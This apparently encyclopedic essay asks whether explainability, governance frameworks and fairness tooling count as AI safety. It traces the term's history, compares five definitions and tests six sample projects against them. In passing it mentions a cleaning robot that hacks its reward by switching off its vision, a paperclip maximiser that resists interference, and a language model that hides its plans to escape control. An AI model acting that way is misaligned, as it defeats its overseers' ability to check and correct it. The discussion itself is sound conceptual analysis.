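# Whether explainability, governance frameworks and fairness tooling count as AI safety work

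## Background: how one label came to cover different kinds of work

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. People in and around the field disagree about which harms the term covers. Some apply it to any work that makes AI less harmful, including correcting a bank's loan model that rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group. Others reserve it for work to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon.

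The disagreement matters most to people who must decide whether particular work counts as AI safety. A foundation with an AI safety fund receives a proposal for a fairness toolkit. A lecturer has ten weeks to teach the subject and must leave something out. Officials write the remit of a new institute, and analysts who count safety papers need a rule for which ones to include. These decisions affect funding, teaching time and influence over policy, and ordinary usage gives little help in making them. NPR was still explaining the factions to its audience in September 2026, when *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described a range of competing voices where readers might have expected two sides.

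### The work and the vocabulary

Explainability covers methods that give people reasons for a model's output, usually after the fact and in terms of its inputs. If a bank rejects an applicant, such a method might show that a short credit history counted most against her. People need these methods because modern models are "black boxes", meaning engineers can read every number inside one and still not know why it produced a given answer.

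A governance framework is a set of rules, roles and procedures that an organisation or state uses to manage AI risks. The bank's framework might specify who approves the loan model, which tests come before approval and which office hears complaints. Two widely used public frameworks are the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Companies that build the most capable models also write frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to certain steps once a model reaches a stated level of danger.

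Fairness tooling is software and procedures that measure or reduce differences in how a model treats groups of people. A bank can use it to compare approval rates or error rates between men and women. If the bank finds a gap it wants to reduce, it can alter the training data, the training process or the model's outputs.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or future. AI ethics, as used here, is the research community focused on fairness, accountability, transparency and present social harms. These terms refer to different kinds of things (a technical problem, a scale of harm and a group of people), which may be why arguments about the boundaries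 between them are rarely resolved.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Worry about superintelligence came first. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea of an "intelligence explosion" to I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993 and added that it might end in human extinction. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build a safe superintelligence. It later switched to studying the dangers, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and gathered the arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His best-known example is a machine told to make as many paperclips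 as possible, which has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering. The paper's account of these years does not include biased lending or opaque credit scores.

The label "AI safety" came later. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who was a founding research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, dates its adoption to around 2015 in an early 2026 blog post, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Krueger describes it as an effort to "legitimize" work on existential risk. On this account, people who feared extinction wanted a name that also covered work like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, because other researchers would find that respectable. A 2015 open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, which some 8,600 people signed, is consistent with Krueger's account.

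Krueger's own example of the broadening is a paper from June 2016 that became the field's standard reference. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of real-world AI systems. They sorted accidents by what had gone wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, or have the right objective but find it too expensive to check often, or have the right objective and still get bad behaviour from poor training data or careless learning. Out of this came five research problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

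- Avoiding negative side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it should not switch off its own vision so as to find none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, even though it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
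- Safe exploration: it may experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it should notice when it has left the office for a factory floor, where its old habits may be dangerous.

None of the five problems requires a superintelligent machine. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they listed the "futurist community" around Bostrom and Yudkowsky as a related group whose work was more philosophical than their own. This supports Krueger's claim that the label broadened, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because the reason they gave was that practical problems make for better research. Krueger is also a committed participant in the debate and now runs a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

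Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", with one question for each. The fairness question is how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate, and the transparency question is how to understand what complicated systems are doing. The policy question is how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning, which is much broader than a company's approval procedure. Amodei and colleagues called this work urgent and promising, and said that much of it was closely related to accidents or overlapped with them. But at the start they had set it apart as a different class of problem from the accidents they meant to discuss. The paper can therefore be cited for including fairness in AI safety, because of the heading, or for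 excluding it, because fairness is not one of the five problems the paper focuses on.

Later researchers mostly took up the five problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of them into small simulated worlds for testing learning agents. The two algorithms it tested became good at collecting the visible reward but failed the tasks in which that reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. But the older meaning of the label survived. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) introduces the field as one that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence, and in the next sentence cites the cleaning-robot paper as the field's landmark.

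### A separate community for fairness

Research on discrimination by algorithms has a separate origin. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace it to people who worked on data mining in the 2000s and echoed older worries about bias in computer systems. The research sped up because journalists at ProPublica investigated racial inequality in software that courts used for pretrial detention decisions, and legal scholars argued that such systems could break anti-discrimination law. In the same years, researchers started to study explainability, because a person judged by a black box has no obvious way to challenge the result. On this account, explainability developed alongside fairness as a matter of fair procedure and had little to do with keeping control of powerful machines.

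Fairness researchers met at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, which grew into a full conference, first held in 2018 and now called FAccT. AI safety had no independent conference when Andrus and colleagues wrote. Its researchers met at workshops within the big machine-learning conferences and at talks in a few laboratories, supported by philanthropists concerned about long-term existential risk.

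Andrus and colleagues compared the fields by the harm each field's researchers feared. They listed extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and "accident" for a third field, the engineering of robots, self-driving cars and other machines that share space with people. Amodei and colleagues had used "accident" for their own subject. Andrus and colleagues found that the fields overlapped in substance but that their researchers talked to each other very little, and called the fields "siloed". Part of their complaint was that a graduate student trained in one of these traditions would learn its mathematical tools but not much about the social problems that the others had noticed. This suggests that safety and fairness researchers were still far apart five years after the 2016 paper, at least in the view of people who wanted to bring them together.

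### "Existential safety"

By then, some of those who worried about extinction had concluded that the breadth of the term "AI safety", which had seemed useful a few years earlier, was now a disadvantage. Krueger writes that people in this camp popularised the term "existential safety" to fight the "dilution" of the older one. Krueger gives the example of Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the British institute, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

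The fullest statement of the distinction came in June 2020, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch and Krueger (2020) considered the systems of the time too limited to threaten humanity's existence, but recognized that they raised ordinary safety problems, such as self-driving cars that might kill someone. They argued that a solution to such a problem could help with existential safety later if it also worked on far more capable systems. If it didn't, it might do harm by giving people a false sense of security. They classed fairness, accountability and transparency separately, as "non-safety issues", because these problems seldom put anyone's body or property at direct and immediate risk and "are thus not often considered AI safety problems".

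They also argued that if AI comes to have a much greater global impact, ethical failures in how people govern it could become existential ones, much as a badly governed human institution can endanger the public today. Transparency and explainability was the first of the 29 research directions they examined. They chose directions from any field for their potential to improve existential safety, discussed possible side effects of each, and did not promise that any would help. So a research topic could fall outside what people then called "AI safety" and still be worth pursuing for the sake of human survival.

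In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch argued that the unqualified term "AI safety" misleads newcomers, because those who come for near-term problems find people talking about extinction, and vice versa. Later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated existing fields by how far work in them might reduce existential risk. Critch thought interpretability, fairness and accountability mattered mainly through their effect on politics, because governments can hardly demand fair or accountable AI until researchers have made some progress on how to build it.

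Some researchers preferred to keep the term broad. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts the 2016 list of accidents with a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which defined safety more broadly to cover monitoring and systemic effects, including cybersecurity threats that AI makes worse.

### One umbrella after ChatGPT

With language models, the separate communities began to work on the same systems. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only continued text and did not follow instructions. A user could get it to translate a word by writing a list of translated words for it to extend. Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into products that anyone could use. Krueger recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that problems other researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to AI "almost overnight". Racial and gender bias were among the main targets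 of the first alignment and safety efforts on these models. A company could now treat a fairness problem as an alignment problem and assign it to the people already working on alignment.

"Alignment" accordingly came to mean little more than getting a language model to do what its makers want. Krueger quotes a researcher who recently said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. Krueger also finds that people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, though the term covers a larger set of concerns.

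Albergotti (2024), writing from outside the field, reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term among themselves for most of the previous decade. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance at the time considered their fields entirely separate. After ChatGPT, the term came to cover nearly every possible downside of software automation, including which ethnicities an image generator depicts. Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, and the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

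Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, rejects this history. Nelson told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems require, that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work, and that this foundational work "always included a broad definition of safety". On this view, the British government tried to narrow the term in 2023, when it announced an institute for technical issues with future advanced systems, while the United States kept the original, broad meaning.

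Nelson is right that people tried to make automated systems safe long before ChatGPT, and with no thought of superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues themselves cited engineers who had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, and a proposal more than twenty years older to express Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans in formal logic. Nelson's claim about the name "AI safety" is much weaker. The clearest evidence Nelson gives for a broad official meaning is a speech in which the US vice president spoke of young people's mental health, fraud against older people and surveillance of workers, but it dates from 2023, when the vocabularies had already begun to merge. Critch and Krueger in 2020 and Andrus and colleagues in 2021 described how the term was being used, and both put fairness outside AI safety. In *AI Safety, Explained*, even Torres (2026), who regards the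 field's traditional aims as dangerous, writes that it emerged as a subfield of existential risk studies.

Today, however, the broad sense is easy to find among companies that sell AI to other companies. IBM's *What is AI safety?* lists bias detection and mitigation, explainable AI and "ethical AI frameworks" as AI safety measures, on a page that also covers loss of control and existential risk. Credo AI's *AI Safety*, a glossary entry from a governance software vendor, puts fairness and interpretability next to alignment, and cites the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as "Key Frameworks Supporting AI Safety". Both pages include all three kinds of work. IBM advertises its own governance software at the foot of its page, and Credo AI's entry still contains an instruction to the copywriter about "TOFU readers", a marketing term for people at the top of the sales funnel. The pages are good evidence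 of how vendors talk to customers, but they don't show that a bias check or an explanation has made any particular system safer.

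## Definitions of AI safety and what each one admits

A funder needs a definition of AI safety to decide whether bias checks, explanation tools and governance standards qualify, and people who write about AI safety use at least five. Some count work against any harm from AI, while others count only work against catastrophe. Some define it by method and include any work that uses the techniques of safety engineering. Safety engineers themselves usually define it by the kind of damage. Official lists of what makes AI "trustworthy" include safety as one property among several.

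### Any harm, or only catastrophe

The harm-based definition is the broadest of the five. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend it as "The Safety Conception" in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety research by its aim, so work can qualify even if it fails. A fairness toolkit that changed nothing would still be safety research, but a cheaper training method that happened to make a model less toxic would not. The definition covers any type of harm, including loss of privacy, economic inequality worsened by automation and the energy used in training. A safety evaluation could also cover harm to the workers who process training data. A project can belong to several fields at once, so a bias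 audit can be both AI safety and AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wrote the definition for research, so it doesn't directly cover a hospital's approval procedure. But they include proposals for auditing and governing AI, and extending the definition to the people who carry out those proposals would be a small step.

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked governments for an "expansive" official definition of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025) report in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the institute classed both discriminatory hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms, which come from a system that fails or behaves unexpectedly.

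Under the catastrophic definition, AI safety "exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems". This wording also comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject the definition but collected examples to show how common it is. In a 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues described "The AI Safety Problem" as the possibility that sufficiently advanced systems threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a less restrictive description in 2021, writing of research to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" means roughly catastrophic.

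A loan-bias audit is ineligible for a fund that is "exclusively" for catastrophic risk. If the fund is "primarily" for catastrophic risk, the audit is eligible but will probably lose to almost any decent proposal about biological weapons.

It is also unclear how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take their examples from a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues: bioterrorism, cyberterrorism, autonomous warfare, and misinformation and surveillance by states. Surveillance can harm millions of people without killing any of them. Someone could argue on the same grounds that a biased model that screens most of a country's job applicants is a catastrophe. People who use the catastrophic definition would probably disagree, but they would need a threshold to justify excluding it.

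"Future" has also become an awkward word here, and "advanced" now seems better. In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and calls for vigilance about whether its development will outrun human foresight and control. A project on an ordinary present-day model can also qualify if the researchers argue that its lessons will carry over to more powerful ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could report similar experiments and only one of them might make that argument. The catastrophic definition would then admit only the paper whose introduction makes it.

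### Methods, and kinds of damage

Safety engineering is concerned with keeping systems such as aircraft and power stations from hurting people. Its practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the total risk. For a radiology model, they might list the conditions in which it misses a tumour, work out how often those conditions arise, and require a second reader for the worst ones.

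Many authors advise AI developers to learn from safety engineering but don't define AI safety by it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini examine a stronger claim, the engineering definition, on which work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering's methods to AI. They see this definition suggested in a 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a "sociotechnical" form of safety engineering, covering people and institutions as well as machines, could bring together researchers who study ethics and those who study extreme risks.

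The engineering definition easily covers tests of how a model handles unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It also covers studies of badly specified rewards, such as the one that gives the cleaning robot an incentive to switch off its vision, because those studies identify hazards. It does not cover philosophical arguments about why an intelligent machine might seek power. On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reading, it also excludes proposals to license models according to the amount of computation used in training. Work meant to prevent catastrophe can therefore fall outside the definition because of its method.

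Safety engineers also use an older definition based on outcomes. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies it to AI as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk here means the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Complex technology is rarely free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision. Risk also depends on the setting. A diagnosis that a doctor reviews carries a different risk from one that goes straight into treatment, even if the same model produced both.

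"Harm" is the restrictive word in that sentence. Fearnley and Habli explain that, in this tradition, only harm to human health, property or the environment can make a system unsafe. Harm to health means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Damage to property includes wrecked equipment or infrastructure. Industrial standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, use this concept of safety.

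Fearnley and Habli place a loan model's bias outside this older meaning, which follows from the criterion, since a refused loan does not injure anyone or damage anything. They also exclude loss of control over a superintelligent AI, which is harder to accept because an AI that killed everyone would have harmed human health. They reason that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of people's capacity to create value and meaning, which are not physical harms. Applied as written, the criterion should therefore admit a project to prevent mass death but exclude one to prevent a permanent loss of human control without physical harm.

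Habli also distinguishes harms by intent. Safety specialists treat unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event, so stopping terrorists from using a chatbot would strictly be security work. Habli is more flexible about social harms than the criterion suggests. Habli writes that discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy matter whether they belong to AI safety or to responsible AI more broadly, and that safety specialists should take them into account "where causally relevant". Bias in a diagnostic system is an obvious case, because it can lead to the wrong treatment.

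The safety-science and engineering definitions can give opposite answers about the same work, though they are easy to confuse because the same profession supplies both. A complete hazard analysis of a loan model would meet the engineering definition, but it would concern the wrong kind of harm for safety science. A doctor could write an essay against automated triage because patients will die of it, which is the right kind of harm, without using any of the methods that the engineering definition requires.

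### Safety as one item on a list

Governments and international bodies often use "trustworthy AI" as the umbrella term and put safety underneath it, next to explainability and fairness. Three lists are especially well known:

- NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, has seven characteristics: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control.
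- The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its 2019 ethics guidelines: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Explainability comes under transparency.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

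NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international technical specification. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". This is almost exactly the safety-science meaning, but here it is only one entry out of seven. NIST's practical suggestions for safety also come from safety science: simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down.

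The lists name properties that a system should have rather than types of project, and one project can improve several of them. NIST notes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor, and warns that neglecting any of the characteristics can make bad outcomes more likely and more serious. Someone who accepted that warning and used the harm-based definition could call all seven characteristics safety properties. The lists also don't rank fairness or explainability below safety. NIST describes both highly secure but unfair systems and accurate but opaque systems as undesirable. A fund for "trustworthy AI" could readily support a fairness toolkit. The lists cause difficulty only when staff at a safety fund use one of them to define safety.

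TC260's framework does the opposite, making AI safety the umbrella category and putting the principles for trustworthy AI in an appendix. It has separate classes for risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application and secondary risks. The arrangement is partly a matter of translation, because *anquan*, the Chinese word in the title, means both safety and security.

NIST's list may soon change. The 2023 text is still the finished version, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as under revision, and on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment. The draft is titled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The new name probably doesn't mark a move towards the catastrophic definition. NIST's general page on AI is now also titled *Super intelligence*, yet its banner still has icons for health,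 energy, cars and manufacturing. The agency seems simply to have replaced the term "AI" with "super intelligence".

The new version of NIST's framework may not list fairness. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for corporate risk staff, reports that the White House's AI Action Plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The guide advises lenders to keep testing for bias anyway, because fair-lending law still applies to them. If NIST did drop fairness, its list would no longer cover a loan audit, even though neither the audit nor the law had changed. This is a reason not to base a funding rule on an official list alone.

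### The definition people state and the one they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A group's "manifest" concept is the one its members think they are using, and its "operative" concept is the one that determines how they apply the word. Suppose a foundation's website describes AI safety as preventing harm from AI, but its staff have rejected every fairness proposal for five years as off-topic. Its manifest concept is the harm-based one, but its operative concept is closer to the catastrophic one, so an applicant who read only the website could waste a month on a fairness proposal.

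Harding and Kirk-Giannini think much of the field is like this foundation. Their sources for the stated definition are Amodei and colleagues' paper on accidents, a description by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the US AI Safety Institute's account of its purpose, and Wikipedia. Their sources for the applied one are the same Wikipedia article, which also says the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks", and two AI researchers. Richard Ngo introduced the subject by describing the danger that machines much more intelligent than people might not want to obey them, and Samuel Bowman's 2022 overview used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that people often treat research on bias, misinformation and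 privacy as marginal to AI safety, or as no part of it.

The distinction is useful, but this evidence for it is fairly thin. The stated definitions are not quite harm-based, since both Amodei and colleagues and CSET wrote about *unintended* behaviour, which excludes deliberate misuse. Most of the evidence about the applied definition also consists of statements. Ngo's phrase was "AGI safety", which could name a narrower specialism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider and reject that reading, but they are interpreting a choice of words. Decisions would be better evidence, such as which papers a workshop accepted, which grants a fund made, or which topics a lecturer cut from an overlong course. An organisation can test itself by checking which of the five definitions would have predicted its last few dozen decisions.

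### What the harm-based definition leaves out

The harm-based definition would be useless for making decisions if it covered all worthwhile work on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipated this objection and named several kinds of work that the definition excludes. Explainability and fairness projects often share the aims of the excluded work, so the exclusions affect them more than most.

Defining AI safety as work intended to prevent harm excludes transparency pursued for its own sake. When a court or bank uses an algorithm to judge someone, that person may deserve to know the reasons, even if knowing them prevents no harm. An explanation tool built only to provide those reasons is not safety work under this definition, however good it is, though the same software would be if its makers intended it to expose errors.

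Another is recourse, meaning help for people after an automated decision has gone against them. Research on recourse often uses counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the result. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed £2,000 less. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that such an explanation may not reveal enough about the model for anyone to improve it, so it does not necessarily help prevent future harm. They think accountability, too, is mainly about justice for people AI systems have already harmed.

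The definition does not clearly exclude work on recourse. It covers "reducing" harm as well as preventing it, and an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan in March but gets it in April suffers less than one who never gets it. Recourse work would be fully excluded only if "reducing" meant changing what the system does in future, and nothing in the definition requires that. A tool that helps people overturn wrong decisions therefore seems to have a fair claim to count as safety work, though one that only explains correct decisions does not.

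Questions of power and legitimacy also fall outside this definition, because people do not naturally frame them in terms of harm. A government could use an accurate, gentle and well-tested model to allocate housing, and citizens could still object that nobody with the authority to approve it had done so. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini elsewhere include the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. The two positions are compatible if AI safety covers the effects of concentrated power but not the question of who has the right to hold it, though a single project will often deal with both.

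Fairness research has a similar split. Under this definition, safety work assumes that a certain outcome is harmful and can be measured, and research that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. Measuring the gap in a loan model's approval rates is therefore AI safety, but asking whether equal approval rates are fair may not be. The value of the measurement to whoever commissions it depends on the answer to that second question.

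Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out work on the good that AI might do, such as new forms of political representation.

### Six projects under the five definitions

The table applies each definition to two explainability projects, two governance projects, a bias audit and a recourse tool. It uses NIST's 2023 version for trustworthy-AI lists and counts only the entry called "safe". Fearnley and Habli place loan bias outside the safety-science meaning, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss recourse. Most of the other verdicts are inferences from the criteria, and people who accept a definition could reasonably dispute some of them.

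| Project | Harm-based | Catastrophic | Engineering | Safety science | "Safe" on NIST's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map showing which parts of a scan most influenced a radiology model | Yes, if it is meant to help doctors catch wrong diagnoses | No: misread scans harm patients one at a time | Depends: yes if engineers use it to find and reduce failures | Yes: a missed disease damages health | No: it improves explainability |
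| Search for deceptive reasoning inside a language model | Yes: overseers could miss harm that a deceptive model causes | Yes: a model that hides its plans could escape control | Yes: deception is a hazard, and the search may identify it | Depends: there must be a route from the deception to injury or damage | No: it improves explainability, unless operators use it as a live monitor |
| Bias audit of a loan model | Yes: unfair refusals harm applicants | No: the harm is serious but far from mass death | Depends: yes if the auditors estimate risks and propose controls | No: a refused loan does not damage health, property or the environment | No: it improves fairness |
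| Hospital's AI risk-management process | Yes: it exists to prevent harm to patients | No: it deals with ordinary clinical failures | Yes: staff identify hazards and manage the risks | Yes: the failures could injure patients | Partly: safety is one of several properties the hospital manages |
| Developer's frontier safety framework | Yes: it commits the developer to precautions against harm | Yes: it concerns the most dangerous capabilities | Depends: tests and risk estimates count, promises alone do not | Partly: accidental deaths count, but malicious use is a security matter | Partly: some commitments protect life, others protect the model from theft |
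| Tool telling rejected loan applicants what to change | No, on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's reading: it need not make future decisions less harmful | No: nothing catastrophic is at stake | No: it does not identify or reduce hazards | No: a refused loan does not damage health, property or the environment | No: it improves explainability and transparency |

None of the six gets a clear yes in every column. Only the recourse tool gets the same answer throughout, which is "no", though the first "no" is open to the objection about wrongly refused applicants. The bias audit's status depends most on the choice of definition, because only the harm-based definition admits it without conditions.

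The harm-based definition admits the heat map, the bias audit and the hospital's process, but the catastrophic definition does not. Both admit the search for deception and the frontier safety framework. The catastrophic definition therefore includes some explainability and governance work and excludes the rest. A funder who wrote "no explainability" into the rules of a catastrophic-risk fund would reject the search for deception along with the heat map.

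The safety-science definition leads to nearly the opposite conclusions from the catastrophic-risk definition. The heat map and the hospital's process clearly count as safety work, while the search for deception is doubtful until someone explains how the deception would hurt anybody. On NIST's list, the search for deception doesn't count as work on "safe" unless operators run it as a monitor while the model is in use, although many people who worry about loss of control would consider it central to AI safety.

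A small change to a project can change whether it counts as AI safety under the same definition. If the auditors examined the radiology model instead of the loan model and found that it missed more tumours in women than in men, their audit would concern damage to health and would count under the safety-science definition. If the hospital offered the heat map only because patients like to see how the machine reached its answer, the heat map would no longer count under the harm-based definition.

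## Arguments for a broad label and for a narrow one

People use all five definitions, so a funder can't choose between them by pointing to usage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this and ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. Philosophers call this approach conceptual engineering: they first decide what a concept is for, then compare the candidates by how well they serve that purpose.

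They argue that a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's standard research belongs together and help reduce the harm that AI systems cause. They claim that a definition can reduce harm indirectly, because the way people think about a field affects which projects they put first and which experts politicians consult. For example, good research on bias could go unfunded because everyone classifies it as something other than AI safety.

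### Whether a shared aim makes a field

Standard safety research includes projects that seem to have little in common. Philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, while engineers build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs outside a model's intended range. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the aim of preventing harm from AI connects the two.

They argue that the rival definitions do worse. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and a topic like resistance to hostile inputs has no special link to catastrophe, so the catastrophic definition would arbitrarily exclude much of the field's ordinary work. It would also hide connections between problems. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Some catastrophes, such as AI permanently undermining democracy,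 are larger versions of problems that researchers on social harm already study. The engineering definition leaves out the power-seeking question. They generalise from these cases that any definition narrower than the harm-based one loses important connections, and any broader one includes projects that have nothing in common.

Some people who start with existential risk support the claim of continuity. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of today's systems can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. It is a position paper that proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

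But most of these connections concern causes and methods rather than aims. Hate speech and bomb instructions share a cause, and one filter on the training text could reduce both, so the two groups of researchers have good reason to read each other's papers. There is much less reason to put a loan audit in the same field as a search for deceptive reasoning, because those two may share neither a cause nor a method, only the aim of preventing harm. The harm-based definition also separates work that uses the same methods. If one company makes its model robust to strange inputs to prevent accidents and another does the same to sell a better product, only the first company's work fits the definition.

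A shared aim can still be enough to group different kinds of work under one label, as cancer research does with surgeons, chemists and people who study smoking. In AI, though, the shared aim has not yet brought the researchers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers keep mostly to their own groups, with fragile links between them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could fairly reply that they want to change this, but that makes their definition partly a proposal for uniting researchers, not just an explanation of a unity that already exists.

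Their claim about broader definitions seems the weakest step in the argument. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who places most of his own work on the safety side, describes a wider field of systematic thinking about the consequences of AI and how to make them good. This field would include the work on legitimacy and on AI's benefits that the harm-based definition leaves out. If a common aim is enough to unify research, the wider field is unified too, and the choice between the definitions has to rest on their other purpose, reducing harm.

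### Ranking projects on their merits

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much AI harm they would probably prevent, and politicians choose its experts by the same standard. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers any harm but accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two discard some good projects before comparing them.

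This is nearly true by definition, since the best project on a full list can't be worse than the best project on half of it. But it assumes the community can rank projects well, and funders are often bad at that. Staff who have spent ten years on biological weapons may pick better grants within that subject than generalists who must compare work on pathogens with work on credit scores. So a restriction could help funders with imperfect judgment, even though it would only make a perfect judge miss opportunities.

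Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give reasons that don't depend on perfect ranking. Researchers can check work on existing systems more easily than work on hypothetical ones. The catastrophic definition also favours insiders, because in practice the researchers who link their work on today's models to future ones are those already convinced that catastrophe is the main concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about safetywashing, since a company could talk about distant catastrophes while it resists effective regulation. Safetywashing is a risk under a broad label too, and Fearnley and Habli cite the concern that if people mix safety with other good properties, a company can present a general improvement in its model's capabilities as progress on safety.

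One objection to a broad label is that catastrophic risk would get less attention in a community that considers every harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, since work against catastrophe would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect it will prevent less, in which case a community that always put it first would be less safe than one that considered every harm.

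This reply is logically sound, but it depends entirely on how merit is judged. Suppose a funder can give one grant. A bias audit would almost certainly spare 2,000 people a wrongful refusal, while a rival project might lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, the rival project would avoid 8,000 expected deaths, which makes it the better choice. If the reduction is really one in a trillion, it would avoid less than a hundredth of an expected death, and the audit is better. The funder can't run an experiment to tell these two estimates apart. Some people would also count future generations, which makes the rival project look far better, and others would refuse to base any decision on tiny probabilities of huge losses.

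Häggström thinks the core issue between the two camps is whether existential risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker put it, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere, but if it is real, neglecting it would be a terrible mistake. Experts disagree so much about this that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed them and randomly assigned them passages to read, to see whether they reacted differently to different arguments.

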